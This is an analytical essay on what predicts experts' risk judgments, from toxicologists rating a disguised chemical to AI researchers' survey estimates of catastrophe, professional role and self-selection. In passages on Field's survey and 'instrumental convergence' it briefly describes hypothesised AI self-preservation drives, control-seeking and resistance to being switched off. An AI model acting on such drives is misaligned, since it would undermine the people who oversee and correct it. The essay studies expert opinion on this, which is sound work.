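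Opinions about chemicals were better predictors. Canadian toxicologists who thought most chemicals cause cancer gave higher ratings (*r* = 0.44), as did British toxicologists who thought society had seen only the tip of the iceberg of chemical risk (0.42). But these opinions are themselves judgments of risk, so some correlation is expected.

Distrust also goes with higher risk ratings among the public. In the survey of 1,512 Americans, 62.6% of the white men who saw the least risk trusted the experts and engineers who build, run and regulate nuclear power plants, compared with 39.7% of the other respondents. But Slovic reports that the French trusted the people in charge of nuclear power more than Americans did, yet were at least as concerned about its risks.

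In a stricter test of whether general views predict experts' judgments, the researchers gave toxicologists in Canada and Britain the same summary of four animal studies. They called the chemical "Chemical B" so that the toxicologists couldn't react to its reputation. (It was bromoethane, an industrial chemical.) Toxicologists who saw more risk in the world in general were slightly more likely to consider Chemical B a human carcinogen. The correlation was 0.19 in Canada (4% of the variance) and 0.14 in Britain (2%).

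Slovic and colleagues also searched the Canadian answers for the combination that best predicted how much evidence of cancer a person saw in the four studies. Four predictors, including being female and seeing high risk in nuclear power, gave a combined correlation of 0.40. That figure is probably too high, because the search chose the best four from dozens of candidates. Another of the four was trust in authority. People who trusted authority saw more evidence against Chemical B, even though they generally rated hazards as less risky than people who distrusted it did.

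### Feelings about particular chemicals

Values and employers are at most indirect signs of feeling. Slovic (2007) describes a more direct test. In it, 97 British toxicologists gave a "quick intuitive rating" of 30 items, such as benzene, aspirin and second-hand smoke, on a scale from bad to good. They then judged the risk of a very small exposure to each item, less than 1% of the level that would begin to concern a regulator.

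Slovic argues that the second set of ratings should have been uniformly low, because the exposures were so small. Instead, 95 of the 97 toxicologists tended to see more risk in the chemicals they had rated as bad. The median correlation was −0.50, so for a typical toxicologist the good–bad rating accounted for about a quarter of the variance in the risk judgments. The same experts had earlier rated both risks and benefits, and those whose risk and benefit ratings were most strongly opposed also tended to rely most on the good–bad rating, which suggests that some toxicologists use the affect heuristic more than others.

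The test is less decisive than it looks, because a tiny exposure isn't equally harmless for every chemical. Some carcinogens damage DNA directly, and 59% of the toxicologists in the British survey disagreed that these have a dose below which they cause no tumours. A careful toxicologist with that view should rate a trace of such a carcinogen as riskier than a trace of aspirin, and would probably also call it "bad". The correlation would then come from knowledge as well as feeling.

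The result also concerns how one person's judgments differ from chemical to chemical. It doesn't show that a toxicologist who dislikes chemicals in general gives higher risk estimates than a colleague who likes them. Experts who disagree about AI catastrophe are judging a single hazard, so the comparison between people matters more for them.

Slovic reports a study by Yoav Ganzach in which financial analysts judged the risk and return of stocks. If they didn't know a stock well, they tended to see it as either good, with a high return and low risk, or bad, with a low return and high risk. For familiar stocks, they expected higher returns to come with higher risks, as finance textbooks teach. This suggests that training keeps experts from relying on an overall impression mainly when they know the particular thing they are judging.

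### Whether the differences are errors

Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk*, reviewed the nine studies that had compared experts with lay people. They found little evidence that experts judge risk more accurately, which is the usual reason for preferring their judgments, or that the two groups judge risk differently at all. The early studies had weak methods. In the later ones, experts and lay people differed in social and demographic characteristics that correlate with risk judgments, so expertise might not explain the differences in their judgments. In the Canadian survey, for example, 77% of the toxicologists were men, and men tend to give lower risk ratings whether or not they are toxicologists.

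Only one of the nine studies tested accuracy. Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009) describe it in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*. In 1985 Slovic and colleagues asked 15 experts and three groups of lay people to rate the risk of 30 activities and technologies. The experts' ratings correlated at 0.92 with annual deaths, against 0.50 to 0.62 for the lay groups. But the researchers asked about "risk" rather than deaths, and didn't tell the lay people that deaths were the standard. Wright and colleagues also doubt that anyone could be an expert on everything from mountain climbing to spray cans.

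Experts didn't consistently see more risk or less risk than lay people either. Those 15 experts rated 26 of the 30 activities as riskier than each lay group did, while toxicologists usually see less risk than the public. Managers in charge of preventing accidents on North Sea oil and gas installations had similar views to lay people.

In 2002 the same three researchers ran a better test, *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgements of risk*, with life insurance underwriters, who assess applicants' chances of dying. The underwriters and a group of students estimated how often various events kill people and how likely each event is to be fatal. Both groups ranked the events fairly well but overestimated the figures. The students were no worse than the underwriters at estimating the figures directly. The underwriters were significantly better at judging how many times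 more likely one event was to kill than another, though both groups underestimated the differences.

Researchers can sometimes show that experts have made an error even without knowing the outcome. In one study Slovic describes, forensic psychologists and psychiatrists read another expert's assessment of a patient and decided whether to discharge him. Of those who read that 20 out of every 100 similar patients would commit an act of violence, 41% refused to discharge him. Of those who read that similar patients had a 20% chance of committing one, 21% refused. The two statements mean the same thing, so the wording must have changed some decisions. In follow-up studies, the "20 out of every 100" wording brought frightening images to mind, such as "Some guy going crazy and killing someone".

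The toxicology surveys have no comparable check. Eight toxicologists in each country agreed with an official American panel on all four studies of Chemical B, but the panel's verdict was also an expert judgment. If people in industry see less risk than academics do, they may be underestimating it, the academics may be overestimating it, or both groups may be wrong in the same direction.

### What carries over to AI

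According to Wright and colleagues, experts judge probabilities well when the task is close to their daily work and they can learn from data and results. Weather forecasters have plenty of data and results to learn from, and are very well calibrated (their probabilities match how often the events happen). Underwriters get little useful feedback, because a customer they accepted may die 20 years into a 25-year policy.

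Toxicologists are somewhere in between. They seldom find out how many people a trace of a chemical has harmed, and 53% of the Canadian respondents disagreed that experts can accurately estimate the health risks of chemicals in the environment. But they can give animals different doses and count the tumours. In the study of female mice, tumours of the uterus appeared in none of the 50 animals not exposed to Chemical B, 4 of 50 at the lowest dose, 5 of 47 at the middle dose and 27 of 48 at the highest. Given these results, 56% of the Canadian toxicologists and 70.5% of the British chose "clear evidence" of cancer. The results for female rats were less clear, and no answer was chosen by even a third of the respondents in either country.

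Forecasters of AI catastrophe have no past cases to study and can't test for one by controlled experiment. Smaller accidents and experiments on current systems give them only indirect evidence. *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science*, an essay on risk assessment, argues that values influence scientists "particularly when they are working at the limits of their expertise". Consistent with this, Ganzach's analysts relied on a general impression when they didn't know a stock. It is therefore reasonable to expect feelings, values and professional role to predict estimates of AI catastrophe too.

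We can't tell from the toxicology results how strongly feeling, values and employer predict AI experts' estimates of catastrophe, because the toxicologists chose among four labels, from "almost no risk" to "high risk", and didn't give probabilities. The direction of the employer effect might also differ in AI, because AI companies employ safety researchers whose job is to look for dangers, as well as the engineers who build the systems.

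Trainers assess underwriters by how closely their judgments match those of senior colleagues, so a trainee can earn good marks by copying a senior colleague's mistakes. AI forecasters who can't check their estimates against outcomes may also learn mainly from one another. If so, their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

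## Attitude toward AI and experts' judgments of its risks

British toxicologists saw more risk in the chemicals they had rated as bad. AI experts who view AI negatively may likewise see more danger in it than their colleagues. Testing this requires asking the same experts how they evaluate AI and how dangerous they think it is. Two surveys from 2025 come close to doing this, but neither asked for the probability of a catastrophe.

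### Ratings of 71 scenarios

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, surveyed 119 academic AI experts and 1,100 members of the German public. Participants read short predictions of what AI will do or be in ten years, such as "carries out medical diagnoses", "creates many jobs" and "destroys humanity". Each person rated a random 15 of the 71 predictions on six-point scales for how likely the development was, how much risk it posed to them personally, how useful it was, and how positive or negative it would be if it came true, which Brauner and colleagues call "value". A person's average value rating across the 15 predictions is the closest thing in the study to a measure of their attitude toward AI.

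The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from −100 to 100. On average, the experts considered the scenarios more likely than the public did (25.2 against 12.7), less risky (19.3 against 34.7) and more useful (15.3 against −5.2). Both groups gave negative value ratings on average, −4.0 for the experts and −19.7 for the public, but many of the scenarios are unpleasant, so the experts' figure doesn't mean they dislike AI.

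Differences between the two groups can't show whether attitude predicts risk judgments among experts. For that, Brauner and colleagues averaged each person's ratings and correlated the averages across people:

| Pair of ratings | Correlation among experts | Correlation among the public |
|---|---|---|
| Risk and benefit | −0.295 | −0.639 |
| Risk and value | −0.418 | −0.749 |
| Benefit and value | 0.712 | 0.869 |
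| Likelihood and risk | 0.144 | 0.212 |
| Likelihood and benefit | 0.401 | 0.143 |
| Likelihood and value | 0.393 | 0.039 |

Perceived risk and benefit were inversely related in both groups, as in the original experiments on the affect heuristic, but much more weakly among experts. Risk and benefit share about 9% of their variance (the squared correlation) among experts and 41% among the public. If the ratings follow a bell curve, then of two randomly chosen experts, the one who sees more risk will see less benefit about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if the ratings were unrelated. For two members of the public, the figure is about 72%. With only 119 experts in the sample, their true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.45 to −0.12, but even −0.45 is weaker than the public's correlation.

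Experts therefore seem less inclined than the public to see AI as simply good or simply bad, but only in comparisons between people. Brauner and colleagues also averaged the ratings of each scenario and correlated risk with benefit across the 71 scenarios. This correlation was −0.534 for the experts and −0.524 for the public, so both groups were about equally prone to see the riskier scenarios as less useful. Noise may also explain part of the difference in the comparison between people. Experts' ratings varied more from one scenario to the next, so an average over 15 random scenarios measures an expert's general view less precisely, which weakens the correlation.

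Experts' ratings of AI's overall value account for about 17% of the variance in their ratings of its risk, compared with 56% among the public. When Brauner and colleagues predicted value from risk and benefit together, benefit had about three times as much weight as risk among experts and about twice as much among the public. An expert's overall opinion of AI thus depends mainly on how useful they think it is, and only weakly predicts how risky they think it is.

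The sample limits how far these results apply to AI experts in general. Brauner and colleagues contacted about 450 researchers, starting with their own academic networks, and encouraged them to pass the invitation on. Of the 119 whose answers they used, 77 were in Germany. Only 57 described themselves as experts or recognised authorities, and the rest chose "well-informed" or "basic knowledge".

The ratings are also hard to interpret. A single question measured each quality, and only about 25 experts rated any given scenario. Their average likelihood rating for "destroys humanity" was equivalent to 1.6 on a scale from 1 (will not happen) to 6 (will happen), compared with 3.0 for the public. These ratings can't be converted into probabilities, and the ten-year deadline excludes later catastrophes. The experts also rated the personal risk from "destroys humanity" at 30.7, far below "is misused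 by criminals" (77.8) and "knows everything about me" (74.4). They presumably lowered their risk ratings for events they thought unlikely, so "risk" here mixes severity with likelihood.

Brauner and colleagues acknowledge that brief scenarios capture quick affective reactions more than careful thought. Sjöberg's objection that such ratings may measure attitudes rather than feelings also applies here.

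### Do experts expect what they want?

The bottom half of the table shows that experts who thought the scenarios were more useful, or more positive, also thought they were more likely. Experts' likelihood ratings were not reliably related to how risky they thought the scenarios were. Among the public, likelihood ratings rose slightly with both perceived risk and perceived usefulness, and were unrelated to how positive people thought the scenarios were.

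One explanation is wishful thinking, which psychologists call desirability bias, the tendency to judge an outcome more likely because one wants it to happen. Football supporters, for example, may overrate their team's chances. An expert who has devoted a career to AI may want it to do good and so overestimate the chance that it will.

Some of the ratings fit the wishful-thinking explanation badly. Of the 71 scenarios, the experts rated misuse by criminals the most likely (90.5) and gave it the lowest value rating (−92.1). They also thought it likely that AI will prefer certain groups of people (66.7) and supervise our private lives (61.1), and they disliked both prospects. If wishful thinking affects their forecasts, it is too weak to make them overlook dangers that are already visible. It also doesn't easily explain the public's results, because ordinary people have wishes too, yet their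 likelihood ratings had no relation to their value ratings. Experts could still be more prone to wishful thinking, since they have more at stake.

Experts' knowledge could produce the same correlation. Companies put more effort into AI that people find useful, so useful developments are more likely to happen, and experts may be better able to judge which ones are feasible. An expert who has watched a system diagnose cancers well has reason to rate AI diagnosis as more likely and more useful than a colleague who hasn't would. Anyone who expects rapid progress in general might also rate many scenarios as likely and useful without either judgment influencing the other.

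The random selection of scenarios may also contribute to the correlation between experts' average ratings of likelihood and benefit. Each expert rated 15 of the 71 scenarios, so two experts who agree about every scenario could still have different averages. One might draw "improves our health" and "supports me as a helper in my tasks", which experts rated as both likely and useful, while the other draws "destroys humanity" and "considers humans as a threat", which they rated as neither. The first expert's averages for likelihood and benefit would both be higher, so the draw alone can create a correlation between the two. Across the 71 scenarios, the experts' likelihood ratings correlated at 0.352 with benefit and 0.044 with risk, similar to the correlations between people. The draw probably explains only part of the result, because 15 scenarios chosen at random will usually be a fair mixture.

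The difference between benefit and risk is also less certain than it looks. If experts' likelihood ratings were equally related to both, a gap at least as large as that between 0.40 and 0.14 would appear by chance about 6% of the time in a sample of this size.

The important question for estimates of catastrophe is whether experts who like AI think its harmful outcomes are less likely. An expert's average likelihood rating doesn't show this, because it combines harmful and helpful scenarios. Brauner and colleagues have made their data public, so other researchers could separate the two kinds of scenario and check whether experts who value the helpful ones highly rate the harmful ones as unlikely.

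A proper test of wishful thinking would change what people want while leaving the evidence the same. Researchers could promise half the participants a bonus if an AI system passes a certain exam by June and the other half a bonus if it fails, then ask everyone how likely it is to pass. Any difference between the two groups' estimates would come from the bonus. Nobody can run this experiment on human extinction, which almost everyone wants to avoid. But experts differ in how much they want AI research to continue, and those who want it most have a reason to hope the danger is small.

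### Controllable tools and uncontrollable agents

Field asked experts about catastrophic risk more directly. The questionnaire went to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and 111 (about 10%) responded. They rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They also said how soon they would like humanity to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the survey defined as AI that is better than the best human scientists at scientific and technical research.

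Respondents' beliefs tended to fall into two groups. Those who thought that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own were more likely to think that we can always turn off AIs that behave badly and that people overstate the catastrophic risks. Field calls this the "AI as controllable tool" perspective. In the "AI as uncontrollable agent" perspective, advanced AIs will spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control, and technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

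Field says the experts cluster into these two viewpoints, but the evidence is a set of correlations between pairs of beliefs, some of which could be as weak as 0.25. With correlations that weak, many experts could combine beliefs from both viewpoints. The beliefs within a cluster also support one another logically. If an AI has no goals and can always be switched off, it is reasonable to conclude that it is unlikely to kill everyone. An expert could therefore arrive at all the beliefs in one cluster by reasoning, whatever their attitude toward AI.

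The same difficulty affects one of the strongest correlations in the survey. Respondents who wanted AGI sooner were more likely to consider the risks overstated. They were also more confident that AI could be switched off, and those who wanted AGI "soon" gave that statement an average of 3.4, against 1.8 among those who would never build it. People who want AGI may persuade themselves that it is safe, but believing it is safe is also a reason to want it sooner, just as fearing a catastrophe is a reason to delay it. Sensible experts would therefore produce this correlation even if their wishes had no influence on their beliefs.

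Knowledge of AI safety research was a weaker predictor. Field asked how well respondents knew the term "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well. Those who knew it better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variance in that opinion. Field also asked about "scalable oversight", which means methods of supervising AI systems that become more capable than people. Of those familiar with this term, 15% agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the others.

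Average agreement also differed by professional role:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
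| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

Academics and people in industry gave similar answers, never differing by much more than 0.4 points. Safety researchers stand out on the first two statements, but there were very few of them. Field reports that they made up 9% of the sample, or about ten of 111 people. But the career percentages match a total of 86 answers, eight of them from safety researchers, and the averages in the table are consistent with only seven. In a group of seven, one person switching from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" would raise the average by 0.57. Most of the safety researchers had taken part in the same Cambridge fellowship, which funded the survey, so they may have shared teachers and reading lists.

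Agreement with these statements can't be converted into a probability of catastrophe. Whether a risk is "overstated" depends on whose claims the respondent has in mind. Someone who keeps hearing that the risk is 50% but thinks it is 5% should agree that it is overstated, and could still be very worried. Many respondents seem to have held a similar view. Since 43% agreed that the risks are overstated and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, at least 20% agreed with both, assuming the same people answered both questions.

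### Excitement, concern and expected harm

The Pew Research Center surveyed far more AI experts than Field did. For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) invited authors and speakers from 21 AI conferences and received answers from 1,013 who lived in the United States, a response rate of 12%. The survey ran from August to October 2024. Of the experts, 47% were more excited than concerned about the growing use of AI in daily life, 15% were more concerned than excited and 38% felt both equally. Among the American public, 11% were more excited and 51% more concerned.

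The experts also had more favourable expectations than the public. Fifty-six per cent of them expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. A fifth of the experts thought AI was extremely or very likely to cause "major harm to humans" in that time, and 46% thought this unlikely. Among the public, 35% thought it extremely or very likely and 18% unlikely.

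The 47% who were excited and the 46% who thought major harm unlikely could in principle be entirely different people, since the two shares add up to less than 100%. Showing that excitement predicts expectations of harm would require comparing each person's two answers. "Major harm" is also vague enough to include mass unemployment or a few bad accidents.

Experts' attitudes toward AI varied more with gender than with employer. Among the experts, 53% of men and 30% of women were more excited than concerned, as were 54% of those in private companies and 45% of those at colleges and universities. Employer made more difference to trust in AI companies, which many academics evidently distrust more than AI itself. Among university experts, 60% had little or no confidence that American firms would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of experts in private companies.

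Experts were much more pessimistic in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026), a 2025 survey of 76 academics and industry professionals, most of them in Europe. In that survey, 51% expected AI's long-term effect on society to be negative, while only 15% of the experts in the Pew survey expected a negative effect on the United States. The surveys differed in their questions, countries and dates, and Loakman and Lin recruited through university email lists, social media and personal contacts, so it is unclear which difference matters most. Neither figure can be taken to represent the attitude of AI experts in general. Loakman and Lin suggest that practitioners who expect AI to do harm may stay in the field to improve it. If so, pessimism does not necessarily drive people out of the profession.

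In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 how severe 24 kinds of AI risk were, who was vulnerable and who should act, but not how favourably the experts viewed AI. They defined a catastrophic outcome as, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, a far lower threshold than the death of a tenth of humanity. The experts gave an average probability of 21.5% that AI systems with dangerous capabilities would cause such an outcome within five years if governments and organisations took no further precautions.

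Saeri and colleagues asked the experts which risks concerned them most, and the answers only partly matched the severity ratings. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it ranked eighth among the top concerns but twentieth in severity. Experts' concern about a risk can therefore differ from the harm they expect from it, although the comparison isn't exact, because they rated severity only for risks they knew about and chose their top concerns from the whole list.

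### The circularity problem

An attitude scale that includes a question about whether AI is dangerous will predict estimates of danger by definition. Real surveys contain similar questions. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), a survey of Americans, measures general attitudes partly by asking whether the benefits of further AI development outweigh the risks. That question is reasonable for the survey's purposes, but an expert who thinks AI has a 20% chance of killing everyone will almost certainly answer that the risks outweigh the benefits. Researchers who used this answer to predict the 20% estimate would be predicting a belief from one of its consequences.

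The value ratings in Brauner and colleagues' study have a milder form of the problem. Risk and benefit together account for about 82% of the variance in the public's value ratings and 55% of the variance in the experts'. A person who rates a scenario as risky and useless will almost have to rate it as negative. The correlation of −0.42 between risk and value among experts may therefore show only that people consider risks when they judge a scenario overall. In Field's survey, "catastrophic risks are overstated" and "researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks" are so close in meaning that we should expect responses to them to correlate.

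Circularity can also come from the forecast, if people use it to express an attitude. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public, says that its forecasts are probably more useful for understanding current attitudes than for predicting technology. If the same is true of estimates of catastrophe, a person who says 30% may partly be expressing disapproval of AI, which an attitude scale would also measure.

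Researchers could better measure experts' attitudes toward AI by leaving harm out of the questions. They could ask experts how much they enjoy using AI systems, whether a new model makes them curious, or whether they would be pleased if their children went into the field. Beliefs about risk could still affect these answers, since someone who expects AI to kill everyone may take no pleasure in a chatbot and may not want their children to work on AI. Questions about technology in general are safer, because a belief about AI catastrophe should have little effect on whether a person likes trying new gadgets. Brauner and colleagues included a scale of this kind, called Technology Readiness, in their survey of the public. They left it out of the experts' version and asked instead about years of experience, publications and area of research.

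Researchers should measure the estimate as carefully as the attitude. They should ask for the probability of a defined event by a fixed date, so that experts can't express general gloom by choosing a broader meaning of "catastrophe". It would also help to measure attitude long before asking for the estimate, ideally before the expert had thought much about catastrophic risk. New doctoral students would be good subjects. If those who liked technology most in their first year gave lower estimates five years later, the estimates could hardly have caused their earlier attitude.

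Researchers would then have to decide which other beliefs to adjust for. Suppose that experts who like technology give lower estimates, but that the difference disappears among experts who agree about whether an advanced AI could be switched off. Liking technology could still have influenced the estimates, because it may have led some of the experts to believe that an advanced AI could be switched off. Adjusting for that belief would then remove part of the influence the researchers were looking for.

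## Professional role, familiarity and self-selection among AI experts

An expert's job could raise or lower their estimate of the risk of catastrophe. People at AI companies might play down the risk because their salaries and shares depend on selling AI, or exaggerate it because a product that could end the world sounds powerful. Safety researchers may give high estimates because they have examined the dangers closely, or they may have chosen the work because they already thought the dangers were large.

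The two stories about company staff can together explain any result. If company engineers gave lower estimates than academics, a critic could say they were protecting their income, and if they gave higher ones, a critic could say they were advertising. Researchers testing for self-interest need to specify in advance who gains from which answer, and whether self-interest changes what people believe or only what they say in public. An engineer who privately thinks the risk is 20% but tells journalists 1% might well give the 20% figure in an anonymous survey.

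### AI researchers in 2023

The best-known comparison of academics with people in industry comes from an anonymous survey by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, as a successor to the 2022 conference survey. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues wrote to everyone they could reach who had published at six leading AI venues the year before, offering $50 for about 15 minutes' work (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). Of the 18,459 people with working addresses, 2,778 (15%) took part.

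The main question on extinction was how likely AI is to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". It had no deadline, and a future in which machines permanently control everyone would presumably count. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report in their preprint that respondents saw one of three wordings at random. The 661 people asked about extinction or disempowerment resulting from "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" gave a median of 10%, twice the median for the question about AI causing that outcome in general. Losing control is only one of the ways in which AI could cause the outcome, so it can't be more probable than the outcome in general. Since a few extra words doubled the median, we should be wary of reading much into differences of similar size between groups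 of experts.

| Group | Median probability of extinction or severe disempowerment |
|---|---|
| Works in academia | 5% |
| Works in industry | 5% |
| First degree in North America or Europe | 5% |
| First degree in Asia | 10% |
| Had thought about the question "a lot" or "a great deal" | 9% |
| Had thought about it "a little" or "very little" | 5% |

Academics and industry researchers gave the same median, but industry researchers were slightly more hopeful about the benefits. In another question, respondents divided 100% among five kinds of long-run outcome of AI that beats humans at every task, ranging from extremely good to extremely bad. The median for an extremely good outcome was 12.75% in industry and 10% in academia, while the median for an extremely bad one was 5% in both groups.

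Groups with the same median can still differ, especially when many people give a round number such as 5%. Grace and colleagues don't give means by employer, but their data are public, so others could calculate them. "Industry" is also a broad category. Suspicions about self-interest mostly concern the few companies that build the most capable models, but the category also includes people such as engineers who plan supermarket delivery routes, who have little to gain from calming fears of superintelligence.

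The higher median among people who took their first degree in Asia is hard to interpret, because their other answers don't fit general pessimism about AI. On the five-outcome question, they gave the same median as North Americans for an extremely bad outcome and a higher one for an extremely good outcome (15% against 10%). They also expected AI to outperform humans at every task about 11 years earlier than everyone else did.

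All these differences are small compared with the disagreement within groups. The middle half of the answers to the main extinction question spanned 19 percentage points, so you can't predict a researcher's estimate well from where they work or studied.

The survey is now a historical baseline. Its respondents gave AI an even chance of being able to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years, but it took only three. Mills (2026) notes in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased model to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Researchers who have watched this progress may have raised or lowered their estimates of catastrophe. AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024 and describes the results as "coming soon" in its *FAQ*, but they don't appear to have been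 published by early December 2026.

### Familiarity with AI and with the question

Of the 671 AI researchers whom Grace and colleagues asked, 55% said that people's concerns about future AI risks were due "almost entirely" or "to a large extent" to misunderstandings of AI research. If they are right, people who understand the research better should be less concerned.

The results for experience in the field support that expectation only weakly. Among all respondents, 57.8% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, compared with 51.4% of those with ten or more years in their current field and 48.0% of those with twenty or more. Highly cited researchers hardly differed from the rest, and Grace and colleagues conclude that seniority has little effect.

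Experts who had thought more about AI's social impact gave a median estimate of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought about it less, a 1.9-fold difference in odds. Field found a similar pattern for knowledge of AI safety concepts.

Grace and colleagues offer two explanations for their result. Thinking about a subject presumably improves people's predictions, but people may also think about it because they are concerned. Lack of concern can likewise lead people to stop thinking about it. A researcher who finds the first argument about AI takeover silly is unlikely to read many more, so many sceptics never join the group that has thought "a lot" about the subject.

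The same paper contains a much starker comparison, which is probably a mistake. It reports that 71% of those who had thought a lot put the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10%, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. But another table gives the first group a median of 5% on that question, which means at least half of them answered 5% or less. The medians fit the survey's overall results better.

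### Forecasts from four professions

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a more recent comparison that covers more professions. The Forecasting Research Institute started it in June 2025 and regularly asks the same people to forecast developments in AI. At launch, the panel had 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public also answer the questions. Most questions concern events that can be checked later, so the institute can eventually find out which groups forecast best.

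In November 2025 the institute reported no systematic differences between the four professions. It compared every pair of professions on each question where the answer clearly implied faster or slower AI progress. Of 408 comparisons, 32 (7.8%) were statistically significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about 20. The same people answered all the questions, so the tests are not independent, and the 12 extra significant results are weak evidence that the professions differ.

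Small differences could have gone undetected in this panel, since a comparison of two groups of about 70 people each will miss a difference of 0.3 standard deviations more than half the time. But if economists were generally sceptical of AI and industry staff generally excited, as people often assume, larger gaps should have appeared.

Industry staff on the panel didn't predict faster progress than the other experts, which is evidence against the idea that people in the industry predict rapid progress to advertise their companies. However, only 20 of the 76 industry staff worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The heads of the leading AI companies had publicly predicted much faster progress than the panel's median expert. They may have been promoting their companies, or people who expect rapid progress may be more likely to found or lead an AI company.

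The comparison covered matters such as how much work people will do with AI's help, how much electricity AI will use and how many new drugs it will discover. Experts can agree on all of these and still disagree about the risk of catastrophe, so these results don't show whether the professions agree about that risk.

Later waves have covered robotics, economics, security and AI research. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a summary of the eighth wave from April and May 2026, reports the experts as a single group and includes no forecast of catastrophe. The closest question was about AI's overall impact on the United States over 20 years, which 57.5% of experts, 69.8% of superforecasters and 42.0% of the public forecast to be positive. Breaking down the experts' answers by profession would help only partly, because someone who expects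 AI to be good for the country may still see a 5% chance of disaster.

### What company employees have to gain

AI companies have had strong reasons to appear safe. Axios reported in *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) that in September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public. They had to persuade investors that their businesses were sound and governments that their models didn't pose unacceptable risks.

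OpenAI's announcement that week shows how easy it is to find a motive. The company said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that, at first, only trusted testers would get its most powerful cybersecurity abilities. A cynic could call this an advertisement for a powerful model or an attempt to reassure regulators, but it could also have been an accurate description of a dangerous model.

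Employees' private opinions are more informative, especially when they conflict with their employer's plans. More than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills for her November 2026 report that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest models. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Researchers and employees also feared that executives would put profits before safety.

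This fits poorly with a simple account in which people whose income depends on AI convince themselves that it is safe. The theory that their warnings are advertising fits slightly better, because calling a product "too powerful to release" makes it sound impressive. But an employee who wanted to increase sales would be unlikely to call for an end to training or tell a journalist that the company's leaders couldn't be trusted.

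More complicated forms of self-interest remain possible. Mills describes a proposal to keep the most capable models inside the companies, which could still sell products based on them, so employees who support it would not necessarily lose money. Industry-wide limits on development, which OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed, could also benefit a company that is already ahead.

We can't conclude from the report that company employees would give higher estimates of catastrophe than academics. It gives no probabilities, and "many employees" could be a tenth of the staff or most of them. Worried employees also have more reason than contented ones to talk to a reporter. And a model can be unsafe to release because it would help criminals break into banks, a much smaller harm than killing a tenth of humanity.

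Seniority provides another test, because senior employees probably have more money at stake. Fortune (2026) quotes a researcher named Marks saying "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." He thought companies kept building anyway because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. If he is right, the employees with the most money at stake are the most worried, perhaps because they know most about the unreleased models. But this is one man's impression, and several employees told Mills that executives were out of touch with the severity of the risks. Both accounts could be true if senior researchers worry more than senior managers.

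People outside the companies that sell AI can have financial interests too. A safety researcher's salary may depend on others taking the danger seriously, and an academic may need grants from a foundation concerned about extinction. As with the toxicologists, comparing people in different jobs can't isolate the effect of money. It would be better to follow the same people as their interests change, for example by asking researchers for an estimate before they join a company, while they hold its shares and after they sell them.

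### Entering a field and answering a survey

Self-selection can make a profession appear to influence its members' views even when it has no effect on them. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 doctoral students put the risk of catastrophe at 20% and the other 800 put it at 1%. If 100 of the more worried students and 40 of the others go into AI safety, the median estimate is 20% among safety researchers and 1% among everyone else. The medians differ by a factor of 20 although nobody has changed their mind.

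Selection can happen again when people choose whether to answer a survey. Suppose half of the safety researchers reply, but only a tenth of everyone else does. Of the 156 replies, 60 come from worried people, who make up 20% of the population but 38% of the respondents. The mean estimate rises from 4.8% in the population to 8.3% in the survey, while the median remains 1%. The median is more reliable here, but it would jump to 20% if worried people became a majority of the respondents.

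Experts also select themselves by leaving AI companies. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reports that some experts at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies had quit in protest by February of that year. When the most worried employees resign, the average estimate of catastrophe risk among those who remain goes down. A survey would then find that company staff were fairly relaxed, and a critic might attribute this to their salaries rather than to the resignations.

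Self-selection into an event can affect estimates much more than self-selection into a profession. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked the audience at a Harvard University event a version of the AI Impacts question. Before the event began, the median answer was in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% among the AI researchers in 2023. The audience's self-selection probably explains much of the gap, but the study also changed the wording, offered ranges instead of asking for a number, and took place more than two years later.

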